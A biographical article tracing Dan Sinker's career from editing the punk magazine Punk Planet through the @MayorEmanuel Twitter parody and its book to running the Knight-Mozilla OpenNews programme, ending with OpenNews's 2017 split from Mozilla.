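# Dan Sinker: from Punk Planet and @MayorEmanuel to OpenNews and writing about AI

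## Punk Planet, 1994 to 2007

Dan Sinker is an American editor, writer, podcaster and programmer who lives near Chicago. Since 2025 he has criticised careless AI-generated content, and readers of AI commentary are most likely to know him from "The Who Cares Era", his most widely read piece on the subject. He started out three decades earlier with Punk Planet, a punk magazine he published and edited for thirteen years.

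Punk Planet began as a zine, a small magazine usually made by enthusiasts outside commercial publishing. Sinker returned to the form in 2026 with a limited edition of twelve essays. Zines followed the punk ethic of DIY, or "do it yourself", which meant making and distributing your own work without waiting for a company's backing. This still took money and a lot of labour. In the first year, according to Sinker (2024), designers posted their pages to him on floppy disks, and he worked on the magazine through most of the night after a job parking cars. Ads went onto graph paper, and page numbers were glued on. A newsprint printer in downstate Illinois ran off the copies, and small record labels covered part of the bill by buying ads at $20 to $50 each. The writers were unpaid. Until a distributor took the magazine on, the staff also boxed the copies, persuaded shops to stock them and chased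 cheques that never arrived (Sinker, 2024).

### A proposal on America Online

Much of the inside story of Punk Planet comes from thirteen anniversary essays Sinker wrote in 2024 and 2025, one for each year of the magazine. The essays are memoir, and he openly admits that his memory is fallible. When he reread the back issues, Sinker (2025) found that a business arrangement he remembered as lasting for years had fallen apart in six months.

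By his own account, Sinker was a 19-year-old art student in Chicago in March 1994, when he was chatting about punk with strangers on a message board run by America Online, a commercial service that many people with modems used before the web took over. Much of the talk concerned Maximum Rocknroll, a nationally distributed zine whose reviews could determine whether a small band or label succeeded. Nirvana and Green Day had just brought punk to a mass audience, and Maximum Rocknroll had responded by limiting its coverage to bands its editors considered punk. This excluded a good deal of independent music that had no other outlet. Sinker asked why the people on the board could not make their own national magazine, with the same mix of columns, interviews and reviews but a broader range of music.

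Punk Planet kept one of Maximum Rocknroll's rules, the ban on major labels. Its reviewers tried to cover nearly every record that came in, whether loud guitar rock, country, folk or hip-hop, as long as no major label owned any part of the company behind it. In The Punk Vault's *Help Punk Planet Magazine!* (2005), a fan who had just begun reviewing for the magazine valued it as a complement to Maximum Rocknroll because it covered music the older zine would not.

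One of the strangers on the board was Larry Livermore, founder of Lookout Records, Green Day's first label. Livermore lent the project about $600, which Sinker repaid in advertising space. He also wrote a column for every issue. The first issue came out in May 1994. In its opening statement, the editors wrote, "What does punk mean? Your guess is as good as ours." They invited articles, comics, short stories and anything else, and promised to print good work ahead of bad. But Sinker writes that in the first year the aim was simply to come out on time, and quality could wait until the staff had learned how to make a magazine.

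Josh Hooten, an art student in Boston, joined Punk Planet as a designer in its second year. He sent his layouts over a slow modem while he and Sinker talked on the phone, expecting the upload to fail. The staff still earned nothing, Sinker (2024) notes, though advertising paid for longer issues and larger print runs. In 1996 Sinker commissioned a cover story for the first time, instead of choosing one from the mail. It consisted of two sour reports from that year's Democratic and Republican conventions. Around the same time, Mordam Records, a punk distributor in San Francisco, began distributing the magazine. Mordam paid predictably, and according to Sinker (2024) that allowed Punk Planet to pay its contributors a little for the first time.

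### How it ran

Punk Planet came out every other month and reached 80 issues. By its sixth year, issues were about 150 pages long. The usual figure for the print run is about 16,000 copies, but Sinker (2024) puts peak sales at around 18,000, so one of the two figures must be inaccurate.

In *Daniel Sinker*, a 2007 interview with The A.V. Club, Sinker said Punk Planet's staff set ad rates as low as they could so that the smallest labels could afford a decent-sized space. He said they passed some of the income on to writers and sold the magazine on newsstands, where magazines tend to lose money. He called the business "destined to fail from day one". In 2000 a full-page ad cost $350 and a sixth of a page cost $35. Contributors kept the copyright in what they wrote.

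Punk Planet could not pay for foreign travel, so Sinker asked people who were already going somewhere to keep a diary. He also met Jeff Guntzel, a punk drummer who had gone to Iraq with an activist group opposed to the sanctions there. Sinker (2024) recalls asking him for an essay, though Guntzel had never written anything of the kind, and working through it with him. The essay became the centrepiece of "The Murder of Iraq", a twenty-page section in issue 30 (1999). Guntzel later became a journalist.

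The magazine was best known for its long interviews, which focused on why musicians and organisers did their work. The editors also printed practical instructions, called the "DIY Files", on subjects from laying floor tiles to self-defence. Issue 43, in 2001, combined the two in "Become the Media", a 36-page section that Sinker edited with the artist Paul Chan. Readers could learn to build a web page or edit digital video, then read about activists using the same tools. In their introduction, quoted in Sinker (2024), Sinker and Chan asked, without answering, whether an open, decentralised system could raise the quality of media as well as widen access to it.

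### "Death in Texas"

The best example of this method is the cover story of Punk Planet (2000), issue 36, a fourteen-page article by Chris Ziegler about the killing of Brian Deneke, a young punk in Amarillo, Texas. On 12 December 1997, punks and students from a local high school fought in a shopping mall car park, and one of the students, a football player, ran Deneke over in a Cadillac. A jury convicted the driver of manslaughter instead of murder and gave him ten years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

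Ziegler interviewed Deneke's friends, father and brother, a student from the driver's school, the district attorney and the Deneke family's lawyer. The driver declined to talk, for legal reasons, and Ziegler says so, then uses his court testimony in place of an interview. The case turned on whether he had acted to save a friend. He testified that he had seen Deneke beating the friend with a bat. Against this Ziegler sets four pieces of evidence:

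- Another punk testified, at the risk of prosecution, that he had struck the friend himself, about thirty seconds earlier and in a different part of the car park.
- The hospital treated the friend for a single head wound.
- The autopsy put the car's first impact on the back of Deneke's calf, which fits a man with his back to the car.
- A classmate in the back seat testified that the driver never slowed down.

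Ziegler also includes the same classmate's testimony that Deneke had seemed to be hitting somebody. He reports that Deneke's blood alcohol was nearly twice the legal limit, that his friends had brought a baseball bat and a police baton, and that one of them had smashed the driver's windscreen six days before. He quotes the district attorney, who called the fight "voluntary mutual combat".

The reporting is fair but not neutral. Ziegler opens the last part of the article with a crude joke that the driver had recorded on his answering machine, and he gives the last word to Jacqui Balderaz, a friend of Deneke's who wants people to remember him as he was. The cover line, "Brian Deneke was killed because he was a punk", goes further, presenting as fact a motive that Ziegler can only argue for and that the defence had disputed at trial. The article is also somewhat uncomfortable for the punk press,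 because zines had barely covered the story in two years. Deneke's friends complain to Ziegler that national reporters turned it into a teenage rumble, but one friend also wishes that punks had not had to hear of it from a television programme.

Ziegler had asked Balderaz for a sidebar. Sinker worried that it would get lost beside such a long article, so he gave her the page at the front of the issue where his editor's introduction normally ran. Sinker (2024) still ranks "Death in Texas" among the best articles the magazine published.

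On the letters page of the same issue, a reader says they enjoyed an interview with the woman behind a mail-order business but couldn't find its address anywhere, and asks how to get in touch. Sinker replies that the magazine generally leaves out contact details because printing them would mean "we're basically just publishing a press release." He says it interviews people because they have a good story, whether or not they have something new to sell. He then prints the address anyway because so many readers have asked for it.

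### Complaints and replies

Readers and business partners argued with the magazine throughout its run. According to Sinker, whose account is the only one, the head of its distributor phoned him when she saw the Iraq cover, a photograph of bandaged, bloodied legs. She told him he was "committing suicide", since most people still thought Punk Planet was a music magazine. The issue sold out, and she phoned again to apologise.

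When Punk Planet raised its cover price from $2.00 to $3.50, letters about the increase filled the letters pages of three issues. When the price rose by another dollar a few years later, the editors explained that "it was either that or fold up shop."

Punk Planet's politics drew the harshest attacks. On 12 September 2001 Sinker found a voicemail from a long-time reader who called the magazine's attitude to Palestinians and the Muslim world treasonous. The staff responded with "War Songs in Ten Verses", an issue published early in 2002 that collected critical writing on American power, including an interview with a spokesperson for an Afghan women's organisation and pieces on press freedom after 11 September. Two issues later they printed a letter from a man who worked at Fox News and said "War Songs" had changed how he saw his employer's coverage. One letter is thin evidence of influence,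 but Sinker cites it when he explains why an unprofitable magazine was worth the work.

Because of its ban on major labels, Punk Planet was always open to accusations of selling out. Green Day had been on a major label for years when Sinker asked its singer, Billie Joe Armstrong, to let the band appear on the cover. Armstrong suspected a set-up. In his introduction to that issue, Sinker writes that his intentions were "at least mostly pure" and that he told Armstrong Green Day would sell more copies than a lesser-known band. The magazine's columnists also drew criticism. In his farewell column, *Punk Planet*, Livermore (2007) quotes someone online demanding to know why the magazine still let him write for it, and admits he had wondered the same.

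### Books and a skateboarding magazine

In 2001 the New York publisher Akashic Books published *We Owe You Nothing*, a collection of the magazine's interviews edited by Sinker. An expanded edition in 2007 added interviews from the magazine's final years. The Nation's *Fear of a Punk Planet* called the collection well received and noted that Utne Reader, a digest of the alternative press, had nominated the magazine for general excellence two years in a row, against magazines with much more money.

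The book led to an imprint, Punk Planet Books. Akashic's Johnny Temple had casually offered Sinker one, and the offer became useful when the Chicago novelist Joe Meno, unhappy with a large publisher, was considering self-publishing his next novel. Sinker read the manuscript over a weekend and offered to publish it. *Hairstyles of the Damned* (2004) was the imprint's first title and, according to Sinker (2025), sold tens of thousands of copies. *All the Power*, a memoir and manifesto by the Washington activist Mark Andersen, came out alongside it, and Bee Lavender's memoir *Lessons in Taxidermy* followed.

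The skateboarding magazine did less well. Sinker and some colleagues had started skating in the mornings before work, though he described them all as too old for it. In 2004 they started Bail, a magazine about the art and music around the sport. Its masthead lists Sinker as publisher and Michael Coleman, Meno and Jon Resh as editors. The magazine was expensive to produce, none of them knew the industry, and it lasted four issues.

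By then Punk Planet had a larger staff. Joel Schalit had shaped its coverage of world politics as a contributing editor since the 1990s. Sinker (2025) writes that Anne Elizabeth Moore arrived from The Comics Journal as associate publisher in the same year that Cate Levinson became managing editor. Moore later co-edited the magazine with Sinker, and *A Fond Farewell to Punk Planet* (Kelsey, 2007) names both as co-editors when it closed.

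### The end, in June 2007

In 2005 the magazine moved its newsstand and bookshop sales to the distribution arm of the Independent Press Association, a non-profit for small magazines. Six months later, in late October, the distributor wrote that it had cash-flow problems and would pay late. Sinker now thinks Punk Planet had probably not received a single payment by then. He had no savings, and a bank laughed at his request for a loan. The editors appealed to readers, who mailed in $5, $10 and $20 at a time, and bands held benefit shows. The A.V. Club's *Punk Planet magazine goes out of business* also credits merchandise and sales of Meno's novel with keeping the magazine in business.

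The distributor went bankrupt in January 2007. In June the magazine announced that issue 80 was its last, in a statement signed "Dan" that Giant Robot's *Punk Planet ends at issue 80* reproduces in full. The editors blamed "bad distribution deals, disappearing advertisers, and a decreasing audience of subscribers". They admitted that the blow of October 2005 had been worse than they first thought, and that the bankruptcy left them in a weaker position than the distributor had let on. They attributed the loss of advertising to stagnation among independent record labels, and added that the independent bookshops that had cared about selling the magazine were disappearing. They gave no figures for the fall in subscribers, but said they could blame the internet, where music and articles were free, or schools and media that favoured consumerism over dissent, or the belief that punk was dead. They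 also wrote that they were exhausted after fighting their own distributor for a year and a half.

Lost advertising may have contributed as much to Punk Planet's closure as its distributor's bankruptcy. In the magazine's last year, Sinker went through old issues, listed the labels that had stopped buying ads and wrote to all of them. He expected to hear that they disliked what the magazine had become, but by his account only one or two said so (Sinker, 2025). A handful had moved their promotion to MySpace, and nearly all the rest had closed or hardly released anything. Punk Planet had kept its ad rates low for these customers, so its income depended on the businesses least likely to survive a few bad years. Sinker now believes that the magazine would not have lasted much longer even with a sound distributor. He told The A.V. Club that the independent press had twelve national distributors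 when the magazine started and none by 2007.

He also argued that summer that websites had not simply taken over the job. He said the successful music sites mostly ran reviews, and that the web was good for building communities but a poor place for a 20,000-word story. The book imprint and the magazine's site continued at first, but the site closed two years later. Moore left for other projects, and Sinker, who still owed a large part of the magazine's debts, went to Stanford on a journalism fellowship.

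## Teaching journalism and writing @MayorEmanuel, 2007 to 2011

Sinker spent the 2007–08 academic year at Stanford University on a John S. Knight Fellowship, which gives working journalists a year to study. According to AbeBooks' author biography, *Dan Sinker*, he studied how mobile technology was affecting traditional publishing. The subject was relevant to him because his magazine had just lost its distributor, and phones could deliver stories without printing or physical distribution. Sinker says he was the first person to win the fellowship for making a punk zine.

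### Short stories for phones

His next project, CellStories, was a website that published one short story or essay every weekday and opened only on phones and similar devices. Most pieces were 1,500 to 2,000 words long and took ten to fifteen minutes to read. Sinker got them from Akashic Books, from a Chicago reading series called 2nd Story, and from writers he had published in Punk Planet. The site was free to read and did not pay its authors. CIOL, which carried a Reuters interview with him at the launch, reported that hosting cost $55 a month and that he had raised $815 online, enough for about fifteen months.

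Sinker's website dates CellStories to 2008 and 2009, but coverage from the time puts the launch later. *A Short Story In The Palm of Your Hand* (Miner, 2009) described the plan that July, when Sinker was still stockpiling stories so that he would never miss a day. *CellStories Launches* (Gilmer, 2009) announced the opening on 1 September. The site also seems to have continued past 2009, since Marah Eakin of The A.V. Club wrote in March 2011 that it posted a story daily (quoted in Rhodes, *The Problem With @MayorEmanuel*). The 2008 date may be when Sinker began work on it.

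Sinker told Miner that the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, was "the laser disc of the late 2000s", and told Reuters that anyone who expected it to be around in three years was "delusional". The Kindle lasted much longer, but he was right that people would read on a phone they had bought for other reasons. Maestretti (2009), in *The Art of Digital Storytelling*, tried CellStories on borrowed iPhones and thought the pieces were about the right length for the screen. CellStories did nothing for the 20,000-word articles that Sinker thought the web handled badly, because its pieces were at most a tenth as long.

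### Columbia College Chicago

Sinker taught online, mobile and entrepreneurial journalism full-time at Columbia College Chicago from 2008 to 2011, according to his website. Some biographies give 2004 as his start date, when he was still running Punk Planet. *Dan Sinker Joins DePaul as Inaugural CJIE Fellow* (2018), an announcement from DePaul University, a later employer, agrees with his own dates. The Columbia Chronicle (2011), the college's student newspaper, lists him as an assistant professor in the Journalism Department but does not give a start date. He probably started the full-time job in 2008, though he may have taught some classes before then.

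Sinker explained his approach to teaching in a 2009 video, which Joshua Benton transcribed in Nieman Lab's *Punk’s not dead, it’s just tweeting* (2011). Students could copy code, paste it into a web page and get a feature that would have taken serious programming a few years earlier. He said employers had not yet noticed how easy this was, so to them "we look like magicians." He wanted students to spend the time they saved on deciding what was worth making.

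### A parody mayor

In September 2010 Richard M. Daley, Chicago's long-serving mayor, said he would not run again. Rumours spread that Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's famously foul-mouthed chief of staff, would leave the White House to run. On 27 September Sinker registered the parody account @MayorEmanuel on Twitter, which then limited posts to 140 characters. Its profile began "Your next motherfucking mayor." Sinker meant the account as a joke for a few friends.

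The first tweets threatened political reporters by name. According to The Daily Northwestern (2011), some of the reporters played along by following the account, and when well-known Washington correspondents joined them, Sinker realised how far the joke had spread. He began to add characters. Carl the Intern took most of the abuse, Hambone was a puppy, and David Axelrod, a political adviser and friend of Emanuel's, became a companion with a Honda Civic. Sinker planned to use Quaxelrod, a duck with a moustache like Axelrod's, in only one tweet, but kept him because readers liked him so much. By winter the account was a serial in which stories led into other stories.

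Sinker explained that he could follow Emanuel's movements because campaign stops were public and he also ran the Chicago Mayoral Election Scorecard, a website that tracked each candidate's polls, press coverage and social media. Many readers had assumed that the author of @MayorEmanuel worked for the campaign, because he always seemed to know where the candidate was.

When Emanuel visited a company or toured the city's wards, @MayorEmanuel often did too, and he watched the Bears when they played. The dispute over whether Emanuel could legally run also became part of the plot. Emanuel had rented out his Chicago house while he worked in Washington, and opponents argued that he no longer counted as a resident. The Dish's *It’s Only Tweets, Unless They’re Motherfucking True* (2011) recounts how the parody candidate moved into the crawlspace of the house, and later into an igloo. When a court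 ruled the real candidate off the ballot, @MayorEmanuel responded with a long burst of swearing. A higher court later put Emanuel back on the ballot.

Sinker illustrates his method with a story in which @MayorEmanuel and his friends get stuck in the sewers below City Hall. The characters got stuck one after another at two-hour intervals, and Sinker made his readers wait those two hours too. Every tweet shows when it was posted, so ten minutes in the reader's day became ten minutes in the story. Someone who checked Twitter partway through knew no more than the characters did about who would be next. In the TriQuarterly interview *Dan Sinker*, he said other writers had written stories in advance and posted them a sentence at a time, and their readers just waited for the finished version. Sinker admits that he was not fully aware of the technique of telling a story in real time when he started.

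Sinker improvised nearly everything and wrote no plans down. The main exception was the idea of multiple universes, which he set up early and needed for the ending. On the eve of the election, Daley kidnaps @MayorEmanuel and takes him to the garden on the roof of City Hall. There they taste celery salt, an ingredient of the Chicago hot dog, as if it were a sacrament. @MayorEmanuel realizes that one world cannot hold two Mayor Emanuels. The real Emanuel won on 22 February 2011, and the following night @MayorEmanuel vanished into a time vortex. In one of the last tweets, he fades away while Axelrod recites the Jewish prayer for the dead: "I hear Axelrod whispering the fucking Kaddish quietly to himself, tears streaming."

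Madrigal (2011), in *Revealing the Man Behind @MayorEmanuel*, reported that Sinker posted nearly 2,000 tweets in five months, or about thirteen a day. He wrote many of them on his morning commute. Madrigal also reported that the account had several times as many followers as Emanuel's real one. Salon (2011) put its follower count at 39,102. By early April, more than a month after the story ended, the count had passed 49,000.

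### How people found him out

Only Sinker's wife and a few friends knew that he wrote @MayorEmanuel. In November 2010 Danny Yadron, an intern at The Wall Street Journal, noticed that Sinker's personal account had been among the first to follow it. Sinker replied that he wished he were @MayorEmanuel, as he had already told about a dozen people. Yadron wrote again, but Sinker eventually put him off.

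In early February 2011 Seth Lavin, a fifth-grade teacher in Chicago, discovered through a shortened link that Sinker was behind @MayorEmanuel. People used services such as bit.ly to shorten web addresses and save space in tweets, and anyone who knew where to look could find out which bit.ly account had made a link. Lavin traced one from @MayorEmanuel to Sinker's personal account and emailed him. Sinker gave his usual denial, then admitted it when Lavin replied with the evidence. Lavin kept the secret because he was enjoying the story.

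On 16 February the real Emanuel went on a radio show and offered $5,000 to charity if the author came forward. Sinker told The Daily Northwestern that journalists treated the offer as a bounty and that worrying about it took away some of the fun. He wanted to finish the story before somebody exposed him.

Alexis Madrigal, a senior editor at The Atlantic, approached Sinker at about the time of the election. According to Masters (2011) in *Cracking the Twitter Case*, Madrigal's first request went unanswered, so he wrote again to say that @MayorEmanuel should at least tell him to fuck off. @MayorEmanuel did, and soon afterwards Madrigal received an email from an anonymous address with the subject line "OK, asshole". They exchanged dozens of messages, and at one point Sinker nearly pulled out. Madrigal thinks he won Sinker over by explaining that he wanted to write about the account as literature.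 Both men also credit luck, because Madrigal had asked just as Sinker was about to stop.

The Atlantic published the article on 28 February and paid Sinker nothing. He had picked a Monday because he did not teach until Wednesday and expected to be finished with the press by then. Within two hours, reporters were on his front lawn. *Blurring ethical lines*, a column by Roush in the student newspaper, says he was also nervous about his employer and notes that the college had recently sent staff social media guidelines.

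Emanuel went along with the joke. When he met Sinker in a radio studio on 2 March, he said he had a Hollywood agent for him, "so I can get my $5,000 back." In September he came to the launch party for Sinker's book and signed a copy. Sinker told The Daily Northwestern (2011) that month that he still found this bizarre, but it let a politician show he was "a good sport".

### From Twitter to print

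Scribner, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published "The F***ing Epic Twitter Quest of @MayorEmanuel" on 13 September 2011. It prints the tweets in order, with footnotes and definitions of Chicago terms. Sinker told TriQuarterly that the plot was easier to follow in the book than in the online archive, where replies to other users kept interrupting it and his commentary on a Bears game went on far too long. Tweets responding to a snowstorm or a court ruling mean little once people have forgotten the event, so the notes explain what happened. In writing them, Sinker ended up telling the story of the real campaign alongside the invented one.

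The book could not reproduce the experience of waiting two hours for the next character to get stuck. *Legacies* (2016), a reader's blog post, quotes a passage in which Sinker wrote that the account had worked because the story happened in the same time and place as its readers. If it was snowing in Chicago, @MayorEmanuel was complaining about the snow. The blogger recalls failing to explain the account to a friend in a Chicago pub and showing him on a phone instead. A new tweet arrived while they were scrolling. On the day the book came out, Sinker tried to reproduce the effect by writing a science fiction story live on The Huffington Post's Twitter feed.

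### Praise and objections

The best early criticism of @MayorEmanuel was Tim Carmody's *The Two Mayors*, published on Snarkmarket on election day. Carmody wrote that he had never read the account regularly, because his friends passed on the funniest lines and that seemed enough. The rooftop story changed his mind. He found it densely referential and "surprisingly, rather beautiful", and he republished the whole sequence with his own notes. One of his readers had stopped following the account, thinking the joke had run its course.

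The Economist went further in a review that the Poetry Foundation (2011) excerpted at length. Its critic wrote that @MayorEmanuel "may be the first truly great piece of digital literary work". The critic admired how each tweet made sense by itself and compared the whole to epic poetry. The critic also thought the ending made it art, since very little online ever reaches a conclusion, but called that ending over the top and perhaps "a bit sophomoric". When DePaul University hired Sinker, it quoted the "first truly great" line without the "may be".

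In *Dan Sinker*, Jim DeRogatis, a music critic who blogged for the Chicago public radio station WBEZ, called the account a "one-note joke" and asked why a journalism teacher had spent an important election on it instead of reporting. He accused Sinker of helping a celebrity politician look "even cooler", and cited one of Sinker's students, who had said the account alone would have won Emanuel their vote. Steve Rhodes, who ran a Chicago news site, joined the criticism a few days later. He thought Sinker had always been sympathetic to his target, and that the tweets made Emanuel a lovable, sweary pragmatist when the real man was a skilled manipulator of the press who had avoided talking about poverty throughout the campaign. Defenders pointed to the Scorecard as proof that Sinker had done some journalism during the race, but Rhodes looked at it and could not see how it was useful.

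"One-note" is a poor description of a story that began with insults to reporters and ended with a prayer for the dead. The political complaint is stronger. One student's remark is almost no evidence of how the city voted, but Emanuel signed copies of the satire, which he would hardly have done if it was hurting him. Rhodes was more or less accusing Sinker of having written a press release, something Sinker had been wary of publishing at Punk Planet.

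### Three chords and 140 characters

Benton liked the account because he thought it fulfilled punk's promise that people could do something great with basic equipment, such as three guitar chords or a copy shop's photocopier. On the day of the unmasking, he argued that Sinker had done this with Twitter's 140-character text box, and that the 2009 video had almost predicted it.

The evidence supports Benton on the tools. A Twitter account cost nothing, and Sinker could write on his way to work. He had already run CellStories on $55 a month, and he was teaching students to build on simple tools at least nine months before he registered @MayorEmanuel. But everyone else on Twitter had the same 140 characters to work with. Sinker told The Daily Northwestern that the profane fake politicians who came after him mostly missed the mark, and by his account they lacked any connection to the time and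 place their readers were in. He had also spent thirteen years editing a punk magazine, which he credits with teaching him how stories work "at a very granular level".

Benton also does not discuss ownership. Someone who photocopied a zine owned the copies and decided where they went. Sinker wrote @MayorEmanuel on Twitter, under rules the company could change, and then took the book to a large commercial publisher, the literary equivalent of the major labels whose records Punk Planet refused to review. He later turned against Twitter and the other big social platforms.

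## OpenNews, podcasts and independent projects, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Sinker left teaching for a job at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla had just set up the Knight-Mozilla News Technology Partnership with the Knight Foundation, a large funder of American journalism, and needed someone to run it. Sinker recalled in *Endings and Beginnings*, his farewell post seven years later, that the partnership was still "more concept than product" at the time. It took the name OpenNews in 2012.

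### The problem

Many newsrooms already had programmers when Sinker arrived, usually in small, overstretched teams that built interactive maps, searchable databases and other software for telling stories. In Nieman Lab's *More code, more coders* (2013), Sinker said these teams kept writing the same tools, with "everyone building the wheel over and over again." They all needed to handle election results, campaign finance figures and census statistics, for example, but shared little code for doing so. Sinker later worried in particular about developers who worked alone in small newsrooms far from the coasts.

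Mozilla's answer was open source, meaning code that anyone may read, reuse and change. The academics Usher and Lewis (2011) interviewed both foundations for *Lessons from #Mozfest* and found that their aims differed somewhat: Knight wanted to help news organisations, while Mozilla wanted to influence the web. Mozilla's director, Mark Surman, doubted that anyone he worked with saw the traditional newsroom as the most important part of the project.

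The foundations began with $2.5 million and a plan to place 15 technologists in newsrooms. They named the Boston Globe, the BBC, the Guardian and Germany's Zeit Online as the first hosts. Foremski (2011), in *Knight and Mozilla Foundations Join to Spur Media Innovation*, called these poor choices because such large organisations had plenty of resources and neighbourhood papers needed the help more.

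### Fellowships, a website and a conference

About 300 people entered the first competition. Sixty went on to an online course and twenty to a week of programming in Berlin, where they met the host newsrooms. The hosts then sent in wish lists of people and projects. In *Knight-Mozilla Announces 2011 News Technology Fellows*, Sinker (2011) wrote that the five winners had to learn how their newsroom worked from day to day, blog about what they were making, and release their code so other newsrooms could use it.

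Fellowships lasted ten months. OpenNews' *The Knight-Mozilla Fellowships* counts 33 fellows at 19 news organisations between 2011 and 2016. It gives the number of countries as five but lists six. Al Jazeera joined the four original hosts in the first year, and later hosts included The New York Times, The Washington Post, ProPublica, NPR, The Texas Tribune and Argentina's La Nación. Two groups shared a fellow in Kenya. The programme's best-known tool was probably Tabula, which extracts tables from PDF files, a format governments often use to release figures that reporters need to analyse. Manuel Aristarán worked on it at La Nación and Mike Tigas at ProPublica.

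Fellows could only reach the newsrooms that hosted them. In September 2011, Sinker emailed a few people from Berlin to suggest a website about the code that journalists were writing. They liked the idea and asked who would do it. A few months later, he decided that his own organisation would (Sinker, 2012, *Announcing 'Source'*). He hired Erin Kissane, an editor, and Ryan Pitts, a developer at a newspaper in Spokane, Washington. Before building anything, Sinker and Kissane asked developers at the Chicago Tribune, The New York Times and ProPublica what they needed.

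Source opened on 16 October 2012 with articles about how newsroom software worked and an index of code to reuse. Its database linked each article to the code it described, the people who wrote that code and where they worked, so someone planning election graphics could find earlier examples and who had made them. In *Source launches as website for journalism code sharing*, Kissane said newsroom programmers were too busy to document their projects, so the site's staff would interview them and publish walk-throughs. In one early article, mentioned in *Source website brings together the growing community of news developers* (Fernandez, 2018), the New York Times team explained how they made "Snow Fall", an elaborate multimedia feature.

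Knight gave another $4 million in 2013, and OpenNews spent some of it on small in-person events called code convenings, where programmers from several newsrooms worked on tools they could all use. MinnPost, a news site in Minnesota, developed software this way for fetching and displaying election results.

The larger event was SRCCON, short for Source Conference, which OpenNews first held in Philadelphia on 24 and 25 July 2014. Tickets cost $150. The organisers replaced lectures with workshops and group discussions. In Source's *Announcing SRCCON*, they asked readers to pass the invitation to someone who wouldn't normally hear about such events. They had planned for about 125 people, but around 175 attended, according to Mozilla's notes from afterwards. In *Saying Goodbye to Erin Kissane*, Sinker says dozens of other events, many of them outside journalism, adapted Kissane's code of conduct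 for the conference.

### A tyre database in two days

A project from early 2014 illustrates what programmers had to learn when they entered journalism. OpenNews had brought that year's six fellows to San Francisco for orientation, and Sinker wanted them to get to know each other before they left for separate newsrooms. The previous class had spent its working days in small groups on separate ideas, not all of which worked out. Scott Klein, who ran the news apps team at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, suggested that the new fellows instead form a temporary team and spend two days building a news app, a searchable database that readers use to find the part of a story that concerns them. ProPublica would publish it.

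The subject was tyres, and ProPublica's Al Shaw brought a government data set that graded them for traction, tread wear and resistance to heat. He had chosen it because it was small and fairly clean, but preparing it still took most of the first day. In ProPublica's *How to Make a News App in Two Days*, Ben Chartoff describes sorting out the column for tyre sizes. Some entries were complete, such as "P225/50R16 91S", while others just said "16". He wrote rules that recognised the different formats and split each entry into as many as eight measurements.

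Meanwhile, Aurelia Moser had designed a chart using made-up data. It broke when she tried the real figures, because every brand had a different number of models with different names. She got a simpler version working by counting how many of a brand's tyres had received each grade.

Harlo Holmes took on the most ambitious part, connecting the ratings to drivers' complaints and accident reports. The two sets of records shared no identification number, and people filing complaints often misspelled the names of their tyres. Holmes wrote a script that measured how similar two names were and paired the most likely matches. She estimated that it was right almost 90 per cent of the time. It had trouble with similar products such as the Firestone GTX and the Firestone GTA, so she added a second check, after which she found no false matches. She said she had done no proper benchmarking because two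 days did not leave enough time for it.

ProPublica left the complaints out. Shaw explained that his team would normally have spent a few weeks checking Holmes's work, and that even one wrong match could mislead a reader about the safety of a tyre. Brian Jacobs dropped the overall brand comparisons from his design because gaps in the data could have made them misleading. The result, Tire Tracker, let drivers look up their tyres and compare the official grades with those of other brands.

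The app went live about two weeks later, and ProPublica's *Tire Tracker* page still has a partial copy. A year later, Nieman Lab's *What Knight-Mozilla OpenNews has learned about preparing non-journalists for the newsroom* (2015) reported that the fellows had been unable to publish the project because of problems verifying the data. Those problems did keep the complaints from being published, but the app went live, and the reporter may have confused the two.

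In Source's *Lessons from the ProPublica/OpenNews Popup News Apps Team*, Sinker called the result "not only useful but important". Shaw's description of it as an exercise seems fairer, since the most newsworthy part was missing. It worked as training, though. Sinker and his colleague Erika Owens had dropped a plan for the fellows to teach each other in a formal session, thinking it would make strangers nervous, but then watched them teach each other anyway for two days. The fellows also learned how much more checking a newsroom needs before it publishes. Marcos Vanetta, who went on to The Texas Tribune, told Nieman Lab that software developers expect to fix mistakes later, whereas a news organisation has to protect its reputation.

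### What the fellowships achieved

Some fellows had a confusing year. Brian Abelson was often at the same conferences as his supervisor at The New York Times, so he assumed everyone at the paper knew where he was, but only his supervisor did. Friedrich Lindenberg found that Spiegel Online wanted him to "make [data journalism] happen for them", and he took a while to see that he should spend less time programming and more time getting people to work together. Stijn Debrouwere was surprised by how many people took him for an expert on everything. OpenNews expected fellows to blog, teach, travel to conferences and write open-source software on top of their newsroom work, and Owens often had to ask whether they had time for it all.

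In 2017 the Knight Foundation published an evaluation by the research group Network Impact, which had interviewed and surveyed participants. Nieman Lab's *With $1.1 million in funding from Knight, OpenNews is becoming an independent* (2017) summarised the results. Fellows had mostly met their own goals, such as learning new skills and contributing to open-source tools. They thought they had done less well at helping their hosts tell better stories or giving reporters tools. The obstacles they named most often were colleagues who misunderstood their role and newsrooms that would not change how they worked.

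OpenNews often says that 85 per cent of fellows stayed in journalism or a neighbouring field. The figure is based on the 26 fellows who answered the question and leaves out seven others. It also depends on a broad definition of journalism. In 2015, only a handful of the about 18 former fellows had taken newsroom jobs, and most had gone to civic start-ups, data companies or charities. Kissane said this didn't worry OpenNews, because the former fellows were still using their skills for the public good.

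Foremski's 2011 objection also proved fairly accurate. OpenNews later placed fellows with smaller organisations, but the evaluators found that former fellows preferred digital start-ups and large newsrooms. They warned that small and mid-sized news organisations, which arguably needed technical help more, would struggle to attract them.

The evaluators were more positive about the wider network. More than 1,100 people had taken part in OpenNews activities, and Network Impact's *OpenNews* describes fellows as "bridge-spanners" who connected groups that otherwise had little contact. In its survey, 88 per cent of respondents said that taking part had made them argue more for diversity and gender balance in technology. The answers were self-reported, and many respondents had presumably cared about the subject before they joined. Still, the programme seems to have been better at ending programmers'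 isolation from each other than at changing the newsrooms where they worked.

### Leaving Mozilla

OpenNews separated from Mozilla in February 2017. Sinker told Nieman Lab that OpenNews's work had drifted far from promoting the open web. It took some effort to explain how the web would benefit from helping a lone developer in a small newsroom or trying to make technical teams more diverse, and staff wanted to be able to justify this work by its benefit to journalism instead. Surman's interest in newsrooms had always been secondary, so the split is not very surprising, and it appears to have been friendly.

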